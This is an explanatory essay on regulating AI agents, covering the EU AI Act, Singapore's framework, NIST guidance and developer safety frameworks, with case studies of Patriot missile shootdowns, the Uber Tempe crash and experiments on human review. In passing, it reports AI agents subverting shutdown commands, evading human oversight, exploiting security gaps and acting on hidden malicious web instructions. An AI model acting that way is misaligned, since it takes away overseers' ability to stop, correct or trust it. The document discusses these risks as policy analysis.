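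Tasks do not get harder for AIs by the same amount with each extra hour they take a person, or even with each doubling of that time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

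A regulator could reasonably use the trend to decide how often to revise a rule. But a legal threshold of, say, 24 hours would be a poor trigger, because whether a model crossed it could depend on whom METR hired to do the tasks.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system has enough independence if it produces an output by itself, even from data that a person typed in. Both a spam filter that learned from examples and the school's agent at all five levels therefore count as AI systems.

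The Act does not use the term "AI agent", so a company that builds an agent has to work out which general category the agent falls into. The Act sets separate duties for the underlying model and for the finished product.

The Act's duties for models are heaviest for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model using the many criteria in Annex XIII, which include its level of autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of parameters, and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. The annex sets no threshold for autonomy.

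Providers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It covers agents in more detail than any other official EU guidance. It requires every signatory to analyse four risks, including loss of control, and directs signatories to consider whether a model can operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report of their evaluation results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

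The duties for finished products depend on what the product is for. Articles 14 and 15 apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. A program that ranks applicants for a teaching job is therefore high-risk even if it only makes suggestions to a head teacher, while the school's agent can buy paper at Level 5 without being high-risk.

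Autonomy matters once a system is classed as high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which it is used. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, though it's unclear how a maker can design for that.

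Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The maker has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The consistency requirement is the closest the article comes to requiring predictability, but a hiring program that was wrong about 10% of applicants every year might comply even if nobody could predict which applicants it would get wrong. The Act sets no number for "appropriate" and leaves the details to technical standards, which are late.

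The delay to the standards is one reason the timetable changed. The original Act applied Articles 14 and 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, neither article is binding in December 2026.

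Other rules already apply. The bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and makers of systems that deal directly with people have had to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. If the school's agent emails a supplier to ask about a late delivery, its maker must have designed it to say that it is an AI.

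A law based on intended use is hard to apply to agents because a user can give them a new use in one sentence. Suppose a school's office manager tells its AI purchasing agent to read 40 job applications and pick the best five. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The school could then be responsible for the documentation, testing and oversight measures required for a hiring system, without having written any code or knowing that it had become a provider.

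### Singapore, US agencies and developers

Outside the EU, most of the rules that deal with agents directly are voluntary. Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI) announced a voluntary framework at Davos on 22 January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the main work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. In October it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. The largest developers have their own safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

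| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed area or regulated product | Human oversight; appropriate accuracy and robustness | Technical documentation, test results and stated accuracy |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Evaluations and a report to the AI Office |
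| Singapore's framework | An organisation deploys an agent | Limit its access and autonomy; set points for human approval | Risk assessment and tests before release |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Training or evaluating highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision | Restrict access, monitor, and be able to shut down | Logs, drills and attempts to break the controls |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | "High" or "Critical" capability in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release and, for "Critical", during development | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
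| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | A "critical capability level" | Security and deployment measures for that level | Early-warning tests and, for some levels, a safety case |
| Anthropic (February 2026 version) | For sabotage: heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity to act alone and deceive | Show that the risk is low | Regular published risk reports |

Singapore's framework fits the school's agent best. According to IMDA, the Singaporean regulator that wrote it, the risk depends on factors such as which actions an agent can take, whether people can reverse them, and how autonomous it is. The law firm publisher Conventus Law adds the sensitivity of the field, the agent's access to private data and outside systems, and the complexity of the task. An organisation can reduce the risk by changing these factors. For example, a school could cap the agent's spending, use only suppliers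 that accept returns, and require approval for everything else. The framework lets each organisation decide how much testing is enough.

NIST has so far produced more groundwork than rules. It describes its AI Agent Standards Initiative as having three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also asked the public early in the year how to secure agent systems. A draft NIST report (2026) classifies attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

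Approval rules for agents depend on being able to identify them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, deals with how to identify agents and control what they may do. If a school's agent logs in with the office manager's password, the bank can't tell her £300 order from the agent's, so it can't enforce a rule that the agent needs approval above £200.

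Of the entries in the table, only the October practices come close to using autonomy itself as a trigger, because their description of who should follow them includes "limited human supervision". They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls or policies. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page doesn't count, since an attacker instructed it. This reasonably separates two kinds of fault, although the distinction may not matter to a company that loses money. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit security gaps frequently. This general forecast of behaviour is useful because an engineer can act on it without knowing which gap the agent will find.

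The developers' frameworks mostly require safeguards based on a model's capability. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A model could reach this level even if a person approved every line of its code. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy only as a research area, without a threshold that requires safeguards. Google DeepMind has thresholds for models that could speed up or automate AI research, and exploratory ones for models that might reason well enough to undermine human control.

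Feng and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on whether a model can complete a task alone. They compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that fails unless a user clicks "approve". A test with no user present would rate the Level 4 agent as safer, but in practice the two pose similar risks because the user only has to click once.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a model and what systems it can access, as well as on what it is able to do. The same model could fall below the threshold in a chat window and above it when it runs a company's servers. However, terms such as "heavy reliance" are hard to measure, and the company that does the measuring also profits from the reliance.

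### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to replace voluntary rules with a prohibition. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

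*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by capability, in two ways. The first definition is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition depends on whether a human approves what the system does.

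The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary has no list under that name, but it gives subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities that the new agency would require to be removed. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands.

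Resisting shutdown is the closest of these to a trait of autonomy, because a system that ignores the off-switch removes its user's last means of intervening. But it is still a capability. A system can have it without ever acting alone, and a fully autonomous agent can still stop when told to. An unauthorised cyberattack is defined by its lack of permission, so one ordered by a person would also count.

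The summary gives no test for any of these traits. It leaves monitoring and model reviews to the new agency, so the evidence a developer would have to provide is undecided. The penalties are clearer, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bans. The bill's term "super intelligence" may also cause confusion, because NIST and the security agencies now use it for agents in general. They define it as a system that autonomously executes actions in service of a specified goal, which would include the school's purchasing agent at Level 5. The bill's definition would cover that agent only if the model behind it was good enough at everything else, and then moving the agent down to Level 1 wouldn't make it legal.

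## The case for each target

A legislator who wants one main test for a dangerous system can ask whether a human makes its decisions or whether anyone can foresee their results. The argument for restricting autonomy has four premises:

1. Somebody must answer for serious harm, and nobody can unless a person made the decision that caused it.
2. People should never leave some decisions to machines, above all the decision to kill, however well the machines perform.
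3. An inspector can tell from a system's design whether a human has to approve its actions.
4. A system that acts alone can do a great deal of harm before anyone can step in.

The conclusion is that rules should restrict systems that act without a human. The four premises are independent, so a critic has to answer each one.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm, people usually blame the operator, or the maker if the machine didn't work as specified. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that blaming either is unfair when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one example, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes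 that nobody is responsible, because he holds that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control.

This argument is more about predictability than autonomy. An ordinary lift also runs without a human operator, but it leaves no gap because its maker can predict what it will do.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes an argument that does depend on autonomy. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI hasn't malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, and here he finds nobody who can. The programmers built a system to make choices they couldn't predict, the commander didn't control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

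Sparrow notes that a commander who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. He allows that the same may be true of weapons that are "autonomous" only in being hard to predict. In his view, the responsibility gap arises when a machine chooses targets for reasons of its own, and existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so it includes many weapons for which a commander can still be held responsible on Sparrow's account.

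Sparrow compares his imagined weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that when a militia arms abducted children, the adults who armed them are clearly responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the responsible people in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Having a volunteer would remove some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow, but it's odd to call somebody guilty of a massacre they neither ordered nor could have foreseen.

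Simpson and Müller also deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. If a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame. They would permit a robot weapon that sometimes kills civilians by mistake if it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as the technology allows. They compare it to a dam above a village, which might burst but makes the villagers less likely to drown. If they are right, the problem of responsibility is largely a problem of error rates, which a government has to know before it deploys the weapon.

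Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every lethal attack would avoid his problem for a while. He doubts that armies would keep the requirement, because battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a country whose weapons don't wait for approval has an advantage. Approval may also depend on a machine's judgement. If a pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile, the pilot made the decision, but it's hard to blame the pilot.

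### Decisions that machines should not make

The dignity argument is that killing by machine wrongs the victim even when the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake. In 2007 Sparrow wrote that respect for enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them, and that an army without such a person treats them "like vermin". In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or convey disrespect. But a shell fired from 20 kilometres away doesn't convey much respect either, and a response with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

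In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM), Wallach proposes the broader principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans. He would require designated military personnel to authorise each attack as it happens rather than in advance.

Improvements in AI might weaken the other arguments but not the dignity argument, because no test result can refute it. But it applies to few decisions. It gives no reason, for example, to restrict an agent that orders paper for a school. Even among weapons, Wallach would make an exception for defences that shoot down unmanned missiles.

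### Checking the design and stopping in time

An inspector can learn a lot about an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that connects a model to its tools, based on the impact the agent can have and the oversight it receives. This avoids the cost and danger of a live test.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also define levels of autonomy by what the code lets a model do. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which part of the program runs, then which tools to use, then whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run new code beyond predefined limits, because such an agent could override human control.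 They prefer agents that leave people some control.

They reached this view by collecting claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, then working out how greater autonomy would affect values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They found that risks grow as users give up control, partly because an early mistake can spread through the later steps of a task. Access granted for one purpose can also allow harmful actions, so an agent that can use a bank account to buy things can also empty it.

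Mitchell and colleagues argue this carefully, but they didn't count harms at each level of autonomy. They also attribute part of the risk, including false information and unfair treatment, to the underlying model, so that part is present at every level. It's also hard to say which agents they would rule out. Programmers now routinely use agents that write and run code, and whether one of these is "fully autonomous" depends on how tightly its developer has restricted it.

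A state trying to inspect its rivals' weapons has a much harder job than a regulator that can see the code a company runs. Wallach points out that the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a switch or a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger of acting too fast with a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. A machine with authority to retaliate might have done so before anyone made that comparison. However, the people who caught the mistake had independent evidence, and someone with only the faulty screen and an "approve" button might well have approved a strike.

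A death in Iraq on 2 April 2003 supports both sides. A US Patriot missile battery mistook a Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. That left almost no time to correct the mistake. But according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, the operator had also given the order without examining the tracking data.

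### The case for predictability

The argument for predictability starts from the harm a system causes, whether or not a person approved its action. A family whose house a missile destroys by mistake is no better off because an officer approved the strike. Autonomy is a poor guide to which systems make such mistakes, since a thermostat acts alone harmlessly and people have approved many disastrous attacks. A rule about autonomy is therefore a poor way to protect that family.

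CNA's report, by Larry Lewis, describes several cases of misidentification in war. In May 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan saw people who seemed to be digging a fighting position on a ridge, near another ridge from which the soldiers had been attacked. Their commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four others. The victims had been cutting grass with sickles to feed their animals. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the 2003 fighting in Iraq, 19 of 109 US casualties came from friendly fire.

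From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties by making decisions earlier. For example, planners studied normal civilian life in an area so that soldiers had less to work out under pressure. Lewis concluded that the UN talks should focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on whether a human pulls the trigger.

Lewis's figures show that a human decision doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but they include no comparable attacks by machines, so they can't show that a machine would do better. He considers human judgement essential, provided that people exercise it throughout the planning of an attack. He recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target.

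Jensen (2020) makes a legal version of the argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He says that fixating on the amount of human control distracts from the most important question, whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. In his reading, the rules on precautions require a certain analysis before an attack but don't require a human to perform it. The ICRC reads the same body of law as requiring judgements by the people who plan and carry out attacks. Even if Jensen is right about existing law, states could still require a human in a new treaty.

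Lewis thinks that following the law is necessary but not enough. He cites a study of early self-driving cars, which crashed five times as often as conventional vehicles although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate bad human driving. (The figure says little about current cars.)

Wallach gave reasons to take predictability seriously as a test for weapons, but a weapon that passed it could still be unacceptable to him. He told the UN talks in 2016 that predictability comes only in degrees and that nobody can retest a system that is constantly learning, and he used these points to argue for a broad ban. He also said that risk rises with the power of the munition, and would prohibit autonomous submarines able to launch nuclear warheads. In his later article, he puts the moral principle about life-and-death decisions first.

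There are also two practical objections to requiring predictability. First, a system can be predictably harmful, like a bomb that reliably destroys a whole village, so a rule must limit harm as well as require predictability. Second, opponents can exploit a weapon whose behaviour they can predict. CNA reports that Iraqi forces in 2003 used human shields, misused protected symbols and placed equipment in protected sites. If a machine never fires at vehicles marked with a red crescent, an enemy has a reason to paint red crescents on its own vehicles. A commander wants a weapon that is predictable to its own side but not to the enemy. A rule can allow this if it specifies who has to predict the weapon's behaviour.

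### A simple model of errors

A short formula shows what each kind of rule can change:

expected errors reaching the world = N × p × (1 − c)

N is the number of actions, p is the share the system gets wrong, and c is the share of those errors a human catches. Suppose an agent has 10,000 invoices to pay.

| Error rate p | Human catches 90% (c = 0.9) | No human check (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.001 | 1 wrong payment | 10 wrong payments |
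| Somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |

If the company knows that p is 0.001, it can expect ten wrong payments without a human check and decide whether to accept them. If it knows only the range, it could face anywhere from one to 100. Even if a human catches 90% of errors, ten of the poorly understood agent's errors might get through, as many as the well-understood agent makes with nobody checking.

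Autonomy changes both c and N. A clerk who needs a minute to approve each invoice can handle 480 in an eight-hour day, and at p = 0.001 and c = 0.9 she lets through about one error every 21 working days. Without her, the agent might pay all 10,000 invoices in a day and make ten errors. That is about 200 times as many errors per day, but only a factor of ten comes from losing her checks. The rest comes from the larger number of payments, which a daily limit could prevent.

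Predictability concerns how well anyone knows p. Knowing where the errors fall can help a lot, even though knowing p doesn't reduce it. If nine of the ten wrong payments are among 1,000 invoices in foreign currencies, the company can have a person pay those invoices and leave the agent with one expected error. This prevents as many errors as having a person check every payment and catch 90% of the errors.

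The 90% figure is an assumption, and the model also assumes that a company can find out p at a reasonable cost. The model doesn't account for severity, so a duplicate payment for paper and a missile strike on a hospital each count as one error.

It also ignores correlated errors. An average of ten errors a day could mean ten scattered mistakes every day, or no mistakes for 999 days and then a faulty update that gets all 10,000 payments wrong. A company could survive the scattered mistakes but go bankrupt from the faulty update. The clerk's errors can also be correlated with the agent's. An invoice forged well enough to fool the agent may also fool the clerk, so her average record on ordinary mistakes overstates how well she protects the company against fraud.

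### Gaming the rules

A company can satisfy a rule against autonomy by adding an approval step that does nothing. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, warned UN delegates that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any substantive sense. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who are supposed to judge an AI's suggestions will rubber-stamp them.

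*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a scoring system for agents. One of its grades of autonomy, at which an action goes ahead after a timeout unless a human intervenes, would be easy to abuse. A company could set the timeout to three seconds, give one supervisor 10,000 payments to watch, and still truthfully say that a human can intervene. In the model, N would stay at 10,000 and c would be close to zero.

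A developer can game a rule about predictability by choosing easy test conditions. Suppose a tenth of all invoices are handwritten, and an agent gets one in 100 of those wrong but only one in 10,000 of the ordinary ones. A developer that tests only ordinary invoices can truthfully report a p of 0.0001 and promise one error in 10,000 payments, but customers will get about 11. Rane proposes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that independent testers use a representative sample of the full range of actual uses. This is hard to do for a general-purpose agent, because nobody has a list of all its uses before release.

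Both tricks leave evidence. A regulator can check how often supervisors reject an action and how long they take to decide, or compare the test invoices with those that customers send. If a rule requires only that an approval step or a test report exist, a regulator enforcing it will miss both tricks.

### Rules based on severity and likelihood

A third option is to regulate risk directly and treat autonomy and predictability as two of the factors that affect it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose this for weapons in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, borrowing a framework from climate science. They consider the hazard, which people and objects are exposed to it, how vulnerable those people and objects are, and what safeguards exist. Autonomy is one part of the hazard, along with the weapon's payload, range and ability to adapt. Under this approach, a highly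 unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact were negligible.

Assessors would rate each risk from negligible to extreme, using a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. They would also consider the quality of the evidence, so a risk with a low estimated likelihood but weak evidence could get the same rating as a risk one likelihood band higher with strong evidence. The rating would then reflect uncertainty about the likelihood, which an ordinary risk score does not show.

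The published grid is only an illustration. Its lowest band runs from 0 to 20%, so a 15% chance of major harm gets the same "low" rating as a one-in-a-million chance. A 15% chance of "serious" harm, the next level down, counts as negligible. A usable grid would need much finer bands for low probabilities, where assessors have the least data.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are partly subjective and that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They suggest weighing how far a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to spare civilians, against the military interest in using the weapon. Their formula multiplies each by how much the international community values it. They don't put numbers into the formula because there is no consensus on them. States that couldn't agree on the word "predictable" would probably find it even harder to agree on these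 numbers.

Scores can also combine properties they are meant to separate. *Recursive Governance* rates an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. But its benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so autonomy affects both scores. The business unit that owns the agent assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it, so both the assigner and the countersigner work for the company that wants to use the agent.

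### Liability for foreseeable harm

Lawmakers could also leave more of the decisions to companies and make them pay for harm they should have foreseen. Reed and colleagues note that the law already does roughly this for people who use agents or machines, whose responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took. With AI, the necessary knowledge is often split between companies. A developer may know a model's weaknesses without knowing that a bank will use it to approve loans, and the bank may not know about the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and assign some responsibility to suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

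Rane argues that liability for foreseeable harm currently discourages developers from testing their AIs for dangerous failures. Ordinary users can't guess how an AI will fail, because it doesn't fail as a person would. The developer could find out by testing, but a victim's lawyer might then use the results to show that the developer knew of the danger. Developers also try to shift the blame to users. In a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury held Tesla partly responsible.

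Rane would correct the incentive by having the law presume that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing a full analysis of the system's behaviour, having outsiders test it, and releasing the data and code behind the tests. This would penalise developers for not knowing how their systems behave, but it would also bring liability close to certification, since both would require establishing that behaviour.

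Strict liability avoids the argument about foresight by making a company pay for any harm its system causes. Simpson and Müller separate payment from blame, since a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even though it was right to sell the drug. Strict liability would therefore compensate victims in many of the cases that worried Matthias, without anyone having to find a culprit. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company that would go bankrupt after a £1 billion accident has no further financial reason to prevent a £100 billion one.

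## Whether human approval catches errors

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to catch them first, and the usual way is to have a person approve each action. The clerk in the invoice example caught 90% of the agent's errors, but that figure was an assumption. Accident investigations and experiments show that real reviewers can do much worse.

### What a reviewer needs

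To stop a bad action, a person needs time, information, competence, authority and attention. A clerk checking a £4,000 invoice for office chairs needs a few minutes before the money leaves the account. She needs to see the original order, and to know enough about the company to recognize that 40 chairs is an odd order for a team of six. Her manager must let her refuse the payment without punishing her for the delay. She must also still be looking for mistakes, which is hard after 300 correct invoices.

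An error can get through if any one of these five is missing. If the clerk had each one for 90% of invoices, and the gaps were independent, she would have all five for only 59%. In practice, gaps often occur together, since a person in a hurry also looks up less information.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). After the system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews vigilant.

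The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed the plane coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They did, killing both airmen.

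The battery's crew could have held fire, but they had little information to justify it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air traffic. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

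The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

Commanders then added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready". That check failed on 2 April, when Patriot shot down the US Navy jet that CNA described. Radar interference had created a false missile track, and an officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

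The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a US Central Command summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch. Both accounts may describe the same order, since readying the launchers made them fire. Central Command also found that operators at two batteries and at the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that each site's report made the others more confident, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent observations would have been.

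The crews also faced far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and some 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as real ones. Patriot dealt with eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, but two of its 11 engagements were against allies. An operator who knew these numbers would have had good reason to doubt an alarm.

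The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown and forbidden Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of action, though luckily no more missiles came.

Hawley doubts that more supervision is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. Their skills can also fade. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

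### The Tempe crash

In the 2018 crash in Tempe, the safety driver Uber relied on to brake was looking down, even though she had enough time, a clear view of the road, three weeks of training and full authority.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected Elaine Herzberg about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as police found possible for the car would have stopped in about 51 metres.

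The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier movements after each switch, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, while the driver took over. But nothing told her that the second had begun. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. (The investigators' early account gave 1.3 seconds and no alert.)

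The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine usually works. She had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about this risk. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but couldn't document how often managers checked the recordings.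 Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one.

Uber's software also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but Volvo's brakes were still a more promising safeguard than a bored human operator.

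### Drivers taking back control

Hawley expected drivers of automated cars to have the same trouble taking over suddenly as Patriot crews had. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take control on a motorway when there was no emergency. They needed about 2 to 26 seconds, and took longer on average if they had been reading. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car normally waits at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. The slowest drivers in the study would miss that deadline.

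People supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Many seem to have expected the car to avoid the object. This is a problem for rules such as the EU AI Act's, which rely partly on making overseers aware that they may trust a system too much.

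### When people improve on the machine

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as an approver does.

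The researchers measured differences in units of g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

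Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together | Change in the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 63% fewer |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 15% more |

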